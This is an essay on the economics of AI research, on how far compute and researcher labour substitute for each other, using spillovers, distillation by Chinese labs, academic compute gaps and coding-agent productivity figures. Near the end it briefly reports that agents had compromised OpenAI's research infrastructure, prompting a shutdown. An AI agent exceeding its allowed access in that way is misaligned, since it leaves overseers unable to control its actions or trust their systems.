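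Knowledge spreads between laboratories most obviously through published papers. Google researchers described the transformer in 2017, and every other company could use it without repeating the search that led to it. Open weights, the downloadable files of a trained model, give other laboratories both the idea and the product of the training compute. People who change jobs bring knowledge of what failed, which companies rarely publish.

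A company can also train its own model on a rival model's answers to large numbers of questions, which the industry calls distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports results for smaller models distilled from R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 percent on a mathematics test, where R1 scored 97.3, and 62.1 percent on a set of hard science questions, where R1 scored 71.5. The method needs only about 4 billion tokens of R1's output. It works much less well for very small models, and a distilled model may do well on the tested skills but poorly on others.

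Sometimes a laboratory needs less money and compute just because it knows that an idea has worked elsewhere. Suppose it has twenty plausible ideas, only one of them is any good, and a proper test of each costs $10 million. A rival's announcement that points to the right one could save the laboratory up to $190 million. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein structures, outsiders knew only the outline of the design. Within seven months, a small academic team had used roughly half the training compute to build a system that scored 80.3 on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2. Several laboratories also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, and some used several times less compute.

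### The economics of spillovers

The economist Zvi Griliches set out the standard model in 1979, in a paper reprinted as Griliches (1998), *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*. A firm's output depends on its ordinary inputs X, its own stock of research R(own) and the whole industry's stock R(all):

Y = B × X^(1 − γ) × R(own)^γ × R(all)^μ

The exponent γ measures how much a firm gains from its own research, and μ measures how much it gains from the common pool. With γ = 0.1 and μ = 0.2, a small firm that doubles its research produces 7 percent more. If every firm doubles its research, each produces 23 percent more, because the exponents add up to 0.3.

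We can't estimate μ by comparing firms within an industry, because they all draw on the same pool, so R(all) looks like part of the constant B. The comparison shows what one firm would lose by cutting its research, but not what would happen if every firm did.

In a later survey, *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, Griliches (1998) counted only ideas that one research team borrows from another as true spillovers. A bank that buys a better computer for the same price benefits from the computer maker's research, but this is not a true spillover because the bank's own researchers have learned nothing. Griliches concluded that spillovers exist and may be large, but warned that successful innovations are overrepresented in the evidence and that secrecy can delay the effects considerably.

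A competitor's research gives a firm ideas, but it also improves the competitor's products, which take away the firm's customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated these two effects, spillovers and rivalry, for American firms. They measured how close firms were in technology by the overlap of their patents, and how directly they competed by the overlap of their sales. They used changes in tax incentives to isolate variation in research spending that didn't simply reflect good ideas. The spillovers outweighed the rivalry, and the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for the research.

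Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the data to 2015 and estimated a return to society of 57.7 percent and a private return of 13.6 percent. Research by a firm's competitors lowered its market value and its patenting. Comparing AI companies by revenue or market value would therefore mix the effects of learning from each other with those of losing customers to each other. Measures of algorithmic efficiency avoid some of this problem, though a company that loses customers will eventually have less money for research.

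### A tenth of the compute

Spillovers can hide much of the effect of a cut in compute. Suppose a laboratory with α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, so that compute and labour are fairly strong complements, has its compute cut to a tenth. Its own research falls to 0.24 of the former level. If half of its progress used to come from its own research and half from other laboratories, which keep all their chips, its total progress falls only to 0.5 × 0.24 + 0.5 = 0.62 of the former level.

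If one laboratory lost nine-tenths of its compute, its progress would fall to 0.55 of the original level if compute and labour were perfect substitutes and nothing came from outside. Spillovers from other laboratories keep its progress above that level, so an observer who ignores them would infer that researchers replace compute even more easily than perfect substitution allows. If every laboratory loses nine-tenths of its compute, the half of progress that comes from outside shrinks too, and progress falls to 0.24.

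| Share of progress from outside | Progress if one laboratory is cut | ρ the observer infers | σ the observer infers | Progress if all are cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.62 | above 1 | none possible | 0.24 |

If only a tenth of a company's progress comes from outside, the complements already look like Cobb-Douglas inputs. It is hard to imagine any AI company that gets less than that from others.

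The example treats outside knowledge as free, but a laboratory needs people and chips to reproduce a rival's method. Griliches also allowed that a firm's own research might affect how much it can borrow. If progress is instead the geometric average of the laboratory's own research and outside research, the cut lowers progress to 0.49. The observer then infers a σ of about 4, which is more plausible but still wrong.

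### Chinese companies with fewer chips

The most tempting natural comparison is with Chinese AI companies, because the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market after the 2022 controls, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and speculatively guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

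Yet the Chinese companies have stayed fairly close. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. On that index, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, 3 points behind when R1 came out in January 2025 and 9 points behind that November, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the think tank SCSP. A later comparison has Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag could reach nine months.

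Chinese researchers may have made up for their lack of chips by finding better methods. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the analyst Brendan Burke says Chinese laboratories found ways to cut the compute needed for attention, the part of a model that relates each piece of text to the others, by a factor of about ten. He thinks they did so because they had less compute, while American laboratories at first just used more. This is partly plausible, because trying a risky new method takes less compute when the training run is small, and DeepSeek's published methods for attention and reinforcement learning are real contributions.

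Alternatively, the Chinese companies may have borrowed the results of American experiments. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, and says the company redirected almost half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs. In September 2026 three US security agencies made similar accusations against six companies and claimed that the practice had let DeepSeek understate its training cost, which it put at $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

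Anthropic argues that people wrongly take these laboratories' progress as evidence that export controls don't work. It supports those controls and competes with the companies it accuses, so it isn't neutral, but its reasoning is sound. The volume of copying also matters. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are few compared with the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens, which could have helped it much more.

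Epoch AI doubts that either Chinese laboratories' own research or distillation fully makes up for a tenfold gap in compute. Compute-rich laboratories also have excellent researchers, who developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and they can copy Chinese methods, especially published ones. Distillation more clearly favours the laboratory that is behind, but Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it reduces the compute needed several-fold, though less than tenfold.

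If followers rely on other laboratories' experiments, they should be able to skip many of their own and put a larger share of their compute into final training runs. Epoch AI found no conclusive support for this in the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai, because only MiniMax's share was much larger than OpenAI's. Both companies still ran many experiments, so they weren't simply copying.

Those accounts also raise a problem for the first reading, because MiniMax and Z.ai had few staff as well as little compute. In 2024, MiniMax's research and development compute cost about a thirty-fifth of OpenAI's, and its staff cost about an eleventh of OpenAI's reported salary bill. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn roughly 30 to 60 percent of what their counterparts at OpenAI and Anthropic earn, so if MiniMax pays similarly, it could have up to a third as much labour as OpenAI. At any value of σ, the CES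 function puts MiniMax's research effort, as a fraction of OpenAI's, between its fractions for compute and labour. Substitution alone therefore can't lift MiniMax's effort above a third of OpenAI's, and a company that made a third of the progress each year would keep falling further behind. Chinese companies as a group haven't done that. A high σ alone can't explain why, but spillovers can, and so can duplicated work at the larger laboratories.

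The size of the chip shortage is uncertain as well. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) presents evidence that major Chinese companies still obtained restricted chips, with Tencent as the main case. Companies can also rent chips abroad. An observer who underestimates their compute will overestimate how well their researchers made up for the shortage.

Even a precisely measured lag would reveal little about σ. Suppose a follower has as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute. Its software improves at a rate a through its own research, plus s × G through learning, where G is its distance behind the leader in logarithms and s is the speed of learning. If the leader improves at a constant rate g, the distance settles where a + sG = g. The follower is then

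(1 − a/g)/s

years behind. The table gives this lag in months. The first column shows how much of the distance the follower would close in a year by learning alone if the leader stood still.

| Distance closed by learning in a year | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% (s = 0.5) | 19.6 | 18.1 | 16.4 | 13.6 |
| 63% (s = 1) | 9.8 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 86% (s = 2) | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.4 |

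The follower improves as fast as the leader in every cell, so its growth rate gives no information about substitution. The lag depends only slightly on ρ. Going from ρ = −0.4 to Cobb-Douglas shortens it by about a tenth, while doubling the speed of learning, which nobody has measured, halves it. Smaller training runs also add to the lag in capability, which makes ρ even harder to estimate.

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a home-grown part and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, returning staff and other channels, and considers what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. In the simple model, the Chinese followers would catch up and then continue at the pace of their own research, which is the number needed to estimate σ. A successful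 crackdown on distillation would be a weaker test. If the lag then grew, the increase would show how much the followers had relied on distillation, provided that chip controls didn't change at the same time.

The Chinese case so far shows that a company can stay within about a year of the frontier with far less compute than the leaders. We don't know from it whether the whole industry could have come as far if every company had been limited to a Chinese compute budget.

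### Universities

Academic groups have had too little compute for much longer. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines the quarter of 650 notable models that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65 percent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. In papers at a leading conference in 2021, teams with industry members reported hardware about five times as powerful as purely academic teams did.

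Universities couldn't keep up in research that needs a lot of compute, even though they had many researchers. This is weaker evidence of complementarity than it looks, because academics had other reasons to leave the field. Companies hired many of them, and universities reward novelty more than another small improvement to a large model. Building large models also takes engineers who specialise in running big clusters, and few universities employ them.

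Academics who stayed in AI often worked on models that companies had trained. Papers about BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, rose from 20 to 65 at the same conference between 2019 and 2021. A student who adapts BERT on one GPU benefits from Google's training run without paying for it. Someone who counts only the university's GPUs would think that the student had produced a good language model with labour and almost no compute. The AlphaFold imitation is flawed evidence for the same reason, because DeepMind had already shown that the general approach worked.

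So the academic record can mislead in both directions. The decline in large academic models can lead us to overestimate complementarity if people left for other reasons, and the success of academic work on models built by other laboratories can lead us to overestimate substitution.

### Research that nobody counts

Spillovers also distort estimates that don't compare companies. To estimate the returns to research, Ho and Whitfill needed to know how fast research inputs had grown. For language models, one of their measures was the number of papers on language processing. They point out that this count misses ideas from other fields. For example, transformers use residual connections, which let information skip past a layer of the network, and that idea drew heavily on work in computer vision. Their other measure, compute and staff at OpenAI, misses academic research and what OpenAI learned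 from its competitors.

Counting every vision paper would be just as wrong, because most contributed nothing to language models. Ho and Whitfill suspect that inputs outside the leading laboratories grew more slowly. If so, total inputs grew more slowly than OpenAI's, and the true returns are higher than the estimate.

With a weight of two-thirds on compute, OpenAI's inputs grew at a log rate of about 1.15 a year, which implies returns of about 0.96. Suppose that half of the useful research happened outside OpenAI, where inputs grew at a rate of only 0.3. Combined inputs then grew at 0.73, which implies returns of 1.5. The half and the 0.3 are assumptions, but the example shows that leaving out outside research can move the estimate across the threshold of 1, even before any correction for fixed compute.

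An economist estimating σ from companies' output could add a separate constant for each year to account for knowledge that everyone shares. This would help if all companies had equal access to that knowledge, but researchers in San Francisco probably hear more rumours than those in Paris. The constants would also leave only the differences between companies, which are the private effects in Griliches's model, so the economist would have a less distorted estimate for one company but still no estimate for the industry.

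Estimates based on prices don't require measuring output, but spillovers still affect them because companies buy what benefits themselves. If rivals can copy a new idea within weeks but can't copy a trained model, a company has reason to spend less on finding ideas than would be best for the industry as a whole. Like an error in the ratio of research to training compute, this gap biases the estimate of σ only if it changes over time, for example because companies become more secretive.

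### When spillovers hide substitution

Spillovers make any change at one laboratory look less important than it is, because the progress the laboratory gets from others stays the same. A laboratory that loses compute therefore looks resilient, as if labour could replace the compute. But the bias doesn't always make the two look like substitutes, because it also makes extra labour look less useful than it is.

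Suppose research output is a Cobb-Douglas function of labour and compute with equal weights, and one laboratory gets ten times the labour on the same chips. Its own research output rises 3.2-fold. If half its progress previously came from outside, and that contribution stays the same, its total progress rises only 2.1-fold. An observer who ignores the outside contribution would infer a ρ of about −0.7 and predict that extra labour could never speed up progress more than 2.7-fold. The true function has no such ceiling, and if every laboratory had received the extra labour, progress would have risen the full 3.2-fold.

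Knowledge that flows out of a laboratory can have the same effect. If DeepSeek finds a way to save compute and publishes it, American companies can use it too, and the gap between them may not shrink. Someone watching only the gap would think DeepSeek's researchers had failed to make up for their shortage of chips. Spillovers may also help compute-poor laboratories less than they do in the simple example, because methods like the transformer save more compute in larger training runs.

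### Trials in which teams learn from each other

A randomised trial removes the differences between companies, but it doesn't stop knowledge from spreading between teams. If teams with little compute read the papers of teams with plenty, the trial no longer shows what the teams with little compute would achieve without that help. Statisticians call it interference when one team's treatment affects another team's result.

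In the earlier four-group trial, with tenfold changes in labour and compute, suppose the true production function is Cobb-Douglas and each team's measured progress equals half its own output plus half the average output of all teams.

| Team | Own output | Measured progress |
|---|---|---|
| Low on both inputs | 1 | 2.7 |
| High on one input | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| High on both inputs | 10 | 7.2 |

Ten times the compute raises a small team's own output 3.2-fold, but its progress appears to rise only 1.4-fold. An experimenter who varied only compute would conclude that it hardly matters. The interaction D should be zero but comes out at 0.31, because knowledge from other laboratories lifts the weakest teams most in percentage terms. After the usual correction for duplicated work, the experimenter would report a ρ of about −0.6, which indicates a complementarity that doesn't exist.

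If learning depended on a team's own research, so that measured progress was the geometric average of the two, D would stay at zero. The experimenter therefore can't determine even the direction of the error without knowing how teams learn from each other.

The standard remedy is to randomise whole groups of teams that share knowledge, such as all the teams in one laboratory. Every team in a group gets the same inputs, and the experimenter compares groups. This is expensive because teams that share ideas tend to succeed or fail together, so ten of them provide much less information than ten independent teams. If the correlation between team outcomes within a group of ten is 0.3, the trial needs 3.7 times as many teams, which raises the cost of a tenfold trial from $660 million to about $2.4 billion.

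The funder could also vary the share of well-equipped teams within each group. If teams with few chips do better when most other teams in their group have plenty, the difference measures the spillover directly. This requires even more groups, but there are only a handful of frontier laboratories. Researchers at different laboratories also know each other, so the groups would never be fully separate.

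An experimenter can stop groups of AI agents from sharing anything with each other, but every agent begins with what it learned in training, including decades of research by people with far more compute than the trial provides. A group with few chips could make good progress for a while by trying new combinations of published ideas. It might slow down once it needed discoveries that only larger experiments could provide.

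After a worldwide cut in compute, real companies could also keep working through discoveries made when they had more of it. Griliches's long lags suggest that this could take some time. A year of steady progress after the cut would therefore be weak evidence that the industry could do without the lost chips.

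## Coding agents as a sudden increase in research labour

Companies rarely choose to increase one research input much faster than the other, but coding agents may have created such an imbalance. They have added a lot of research labour since 2025. If research compute grew much less over the same period, the effect on progress would be evidence about σ.

### What companies and their staff report

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged as of May. Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

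Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. It published the result in the model's system card, which describes the model's testing.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking separately how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported value was only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the wording of the question. The two can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, although the project hardly needed one.

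These answers are weak evidence about the size of the gain. METR recruited a convenience sample, and only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about its trial in early 2025, in which developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about 20 percent. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

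OpenAI's use of agents has risen extremely fast. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute used to run models that write code for its own staff grew 100-fold in six months. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents' total running time had been less than the time people worked. OpenAI cautions that these figures don't measure research progress on their own.

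### What eight times the code implies

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out how much more research Anthropic's staff were doing, given that they produced eight times as much code. The analysis is Kwa's own, and some colleagues disagree with it. It starts by assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI hasn't sped up the rest of their work. If research output is a Cobb-Douglas function of code and other work, with equal weights, then it has risen by a factor of

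8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.83.

Kwa calls this the researcher uplift. An uplift of 2.83 means that AI is as useful as making every researcher 2.83 times as fast at everything. Hiring 2.83 times as many people would help less, because some would duplicate each other's work.

Kwa then replaces the Cobb-Douglas function with a CES function, which has its own elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work. Call it s, to distinguish it from the σ between labour and compute. Let β be the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, g the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, M the increase in code output and U the uplift. If researchers divide their time in the best way both before and after AI arrives, then

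U = [β × g^(s − 1) + 1 − β]^(1/(s − 1)) and M = g^s / U^(s − 1).

Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but M is 8, so each value of s implies a value of g and therefore of U. The table gives these values for a researcher who works ten hours a day and used to spend five of them coding.

| s | Coding speed-up (g) | Hours spent coding | Hours spent on other work | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
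| 0.5 | 23.3× | 1.7 | 8.3 | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 5 | 5 | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 8.3 | 1.7 | 2.91× |

In each row, the researcher writes code that would once have taken 40 hours. If coding and other work are complements, the extra code adds little by itself, but AI must have made coding extremely fast, which frees several hours for other work. If they are substitutes, the extra code is worth more, but the researcher produces it partly by doing less other work. The differences in the code's value and in the time left for other work almost cancel out, so the uplift stays within 3 percent of 2.83 for any s between 0.5 and 2.

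The cancellation is a coincidence of the number 8. Near s = 1, changing s by a small amount Δs changes the logarithm of the uplift by

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × Δs.

The term in square brackets is zero when M = e², or about 7.4. If researchers eventually write 100 times as much code as before, Kwa's equations give an uplift of 3.8 at s = 0.5, 10 at s = 1 and 26 at s = 2, so the estimate will depend heavily on s.

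The uplift depends heavily on the share of time researchers spent coding. Kwa chose 50 percent as a typical guess and is quite unsure about it. In the Cobb-Douglas version, a share of 30 percent lowers the uplift to 1.9 and a share of 70 percent raises it to 4.3. The uplift exceeds 2 only if researchers spent at least a third of their time coding.

The new code may also be worth less per line. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase in output by Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code after correcting for wordiness. In a version of the model where AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, that gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of two. In late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, AI already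 wrote most of Anthropic's code, and output then more than tripled within two quarters.

Kwa's overall estimate is that coding agents alone give an uplift of about 2.5. Nate Rush, also of METR, suspects that Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much useful code, which would make the uplift about 1.6. Anthropic could narrow this range by reporting how its researchers divide their time and having people rate a sample of the code. Until then, the eightfold figure supports little more than a rough estimate of between 1.5 and 3.

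### Why this isn't the σ that forecasters need

Kwa's estimate of the uplift depends little on s, the elasticity between two kinds of labour, because a researcher who finishes coding early can spend the saved time planning experiments. But the researcher may still have to wait for compute to run those experiments, so σ, the elasticity between compute and labour, matters for forecasts of automated research.

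The eightfold figure does give a lower limit on s. At s = 0.3, Anthropic's researchers would have to code 114 times as fast and spend only 3.5 percent of their time on it, which Kwa finds implausible. At s = 0, they couldn't have tripled their code output, because they could at most double their other work by spending all their time on it. Kwa concludes that s is at least 0.5. This is useful evidence about how research labour is organised, but it doesn't make 0.5 a lower limit on σ.

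Kwa converts the researcher uplift into the speed of research as a whole using a formula suggested by Greenblatt, pace = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. An uplift of 2.83 then makes research 1.77 times as fast. This is a Cobb-Douglas function, so it assumes σ is 1. With the same weights, the speed-up would be 1.68 at ρ = −0.4 and 1.55 at ρ = −1. No existing measure of algorithmic progress can distinguish these speed-ups, so even a perfect estimate of the uplift wouldn't reveal σ.

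### How imbalanced was the expansion?

Coding agents would provide better evidence if they had increased labour much faster than compute grew, but compute was growing about fourfold a year at OpenAI, by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 and that its available compute had also grown significantly. It doesn't say how large the experiments were. Researchers may have run more experiments because agents prepared them faster, because there were more chips, or because each experiment was smaller.

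A rough calculation suggests that the imbalance at OpenAI was modest. At the start of 2026, the median researcher made modest use of agents. If agents contributed nothing in January, and a day of agent work was worth as much as a day of human work by mid-August, labour per employee would have risen 4.1-fold. If staff were also doubling each year, total labour would have grown about sixfold. Research compute would have doubled over the same period if it grew threefold a year, in line with OpenAI's planned spending. Labour's growth factor would then have been about three times that of compute.

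If compute and labour have equal weights and start in balance, a threefold imbalance between them makes research effort only 6 or 7 percent lower at ρ = −0.4 than under Cobb-Douglas. The true imbalance may have been smaller, because an agent's day of work is probably worth less than a researcher's. Agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

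On the other hand, agents take chips away from experiments. OpenAI's figure for research compute includes the chips that run agents, and the agents' share grew 100-fold, so it can't have started above 1 percent. A rise from 0.1 to 10 percent would have left experiments with about 90 percent of the chips, while a rise from 0.5 to 50 percent would have left them with about half. OpenAI hasn't published the starting point, so outsiders can't tell how much compute agents took from experiments.

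The cost per researcher suggests the share isn't trivial. In August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. Researchers at the 90th percentile used over $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year. OpenAI's costs are presumably lower, but agents for its heaviest users may be approaching the cost of another employee.

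OpenAI devoted a larger share of its chips to AI labour as that labour became cheaper, but this mainly shows that AI can replace human labour in some tasks, rather than that labour and compute are substitutes. Until recently, agents could do very little research at any price, and people previously did much of what agents now do. To learn about σ, we would need to compare the share of research spending that goes to all labour, including salaries, with the share that goes to experiments.

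Agents also help with some tasks much more than others. OpenAI found that its researchers used them more for every kind of work in 2026, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but that high-level planning was still a very small fraction of what agents wrote. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and that staff have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

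A plateau in progress would be hard to interpret. In Kwa's model with s = 0.5, even infinitely fast coding raises research output only fourfold, because researchers still do everything else at the old speed. If a laboratory hit that limit, an observer who counted its agents as general-purpose researchers would think it was short of compute. Buying more chips wouldn't help much, but improving the AI's judgement would. Forecasts of full automation assume that AI can do the remaining tasks too, so this limit has little bearing on them.

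### Faster progress at Anthropic

If companies published their algorithmic progress, forecasters could at least compare it with the increase in labour. The closest substitute is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

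METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but σ concerns the compute used for experiments, which can grow at a different rate.

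Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that experimental compute probably grew faster as well. If AI made researchers more productive, each chip they could use became more valuable, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more. Allowing for this, Tadepalli cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80 percent to less than half. Greenblatt's formula helps explain the cut, because it attributes 55 percent of the logarithmic gain to labour when labour and compute rise by the same factor, and 55 percent of 80 is 44. The argument relies on an incentive, and companies can't always get the chips they want, but the same incentive has kept compute and staff growing together for years. If Anthropic acted on it fully, compute kept pace with labour, so the acceleration can't show the effect of increasing labour alone.

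Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the increase in labour from METR's result. Training compute supplies part of the growth in capability, so Cotra estimates that algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Under a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights on labour and experimental compute, this speedup requires four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the figure to perhaps ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models.

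The implied increase in labour depends on σ, so the match between 10 and 12 is not clear support for Cobb-Douglas. The table gives the increase needed at several values of σ, assuming equal weights and experimental compute on its old trend, without adjusting for ideas getting harder to find.

| ρ | σ | Labour needed if algorithms improve twice as fast | Labour needed if they improve three times as fast |
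|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.2× | 22× |
| 0 | 1 | 4× | 9× |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.3× | 6.1× |

We could also treat the labour increase as known and solve for ρ. Using the staff's figure of 12, ρ is about −0.8 if algorithms improve twice as fast and −0.2 if they improve three times as fast. If the true uplift is only 4, as in the March poll, those values become 0 and above 1. These estimates span nearly the whole range that sceptics and optimists have proposed, and they depend on a self-reported labour uplift and a guess about how much faster algorithms improve.

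The first row is the most informative. If AI labour alone has at least doubled the pace of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, then ρ = −1 with equal weights can't be right, which counts somewhat against the lowest ceilings. But experimental compute may have grown faster than usual, as Tadepalli suggests, or compute may have a weight below one half, which would raise the ceiling.

### A 9 percent return against a 15 percent threshold

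Cunningham and colleagues use the self-reported gains to ask whether AI progress can already accelerate by itself, without any growth in staff or compute. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of log efficiency) > 1

They take the return to research to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last number is about 6.5, because the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about that many points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that an equal improvement in algorithms raises the index just as much. The gain in research effort per index point must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

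One estimate of the actual gain compares Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside the coding agent Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If the older model gave researchers no speed-up and the newer ones made them four times as productive, as in Anthropic's poll, the gain is (ln 4)/16, or about 9 percent per point. By this estimate, the loop was still below the threshold for sustaining an acceleration.

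Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and several of its inputs could be far from correct. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure also measures only the productivity of people, who are one input to research. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 on labour, four times the labour gives 2.1 times the research effort, which lowers the gain to about 5 percent per point.

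The threshold could also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues list several existing estimates, including one in which the efficiency of the whole development process grows tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of threefold raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent. A gain of 9 percent would then be enough, so changing this one disputed growth rate reverses the conclusion.

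The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which agents went from barely useful to indispensable, so the gain from the latest models is probably higher. For a 16-point increase in model score, the threshold corresponds to an uplift of about 12, which is also the figure Cotra reports from Anthropic's staff. But the staff were describing newer internal models. If those models score more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the uplift must exceed 12 to meet the threshold.

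Even an exact measurement of the gain per point wouldn't determine σ, because it would describe how research responded to better AI while laboratories were also adding chips quickly. If compute and labour are complements, the gain will shrink once labour outgrows compute, so a company could pass the threshold this year and fall below it later.

### Records that would make the episode useful

AI companies already hold most of the data that outsiders lack. Cunningham and colleagues ask for much of it, including how much companies spend on inference for research, on which they found no public data. The table lists the records that would help most, based on their requests, Kwa's analysis and the dispute about near-frontier experiments.

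| Company record | What researchers could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Monthly chip-hours for experiments, agents, final training and customers | Whether labour really grew faster than experimental compute |
| Number and size of experiments, relative to the largest training run | Whether near-frontier experiments became scarcer |
| Staff by role and seniority, and the hours they spend coding | How much human labour there is, and the values of β and s |
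| Agents' success rates, and ratings of a sample of their code | How much useful labour the agents add |
| Compute needed to reach fixed scores, at several model sizes | Algorithmic progress, separately from the effect of larger training runs |
| Each team's compute budget, and the date it got each new model | Whether agents help teams with more compute more |

The last record could provide the most direct evidence about σ. Suppose a new agent gives every team 2.83 times the labour. In the Cobb-Douglas case, each team's output rises 1.68-fold, however many chips it has. At ρ = −0.4, output rises 1.59-fold in a team with balanced inputs and 1.84-fold in a team with four times as much compute per researcher. A company with a hundred teams and several model releases might detect that difference, although teams with more chips may also do the kinds of work that agents are best at. The estimate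 would apply to teams within that company, not to the whole industry.

A company could learn more by deciding at random which teams get a new model first. METR has suggested taking AI away from some workers for a month to test how much they would pay to keep it. The same experiment would also cut research labour while leaving compute unchanged. It would measure how agents affect laboratories' actual work, unlike trials in which agents are the only researchers. Finding willing participants would be hard, since developers' reluctance to work without AI has already undermined one of METR's trials.

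Unplanned cuts in compute can also help measure complementarity, if companies record research output as carefully as chip use. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Compute for reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, fell sharply for several weeks. In August, security restrictions on one model, Astra, cut the chips allocated to models of its class by 59 percent in a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, so total use hardly changed. OpenAI published these figures without a matching measure of research output. The July cut also forced teams to rebuild their workflows, which would have slowed them down whatever the value of σ.

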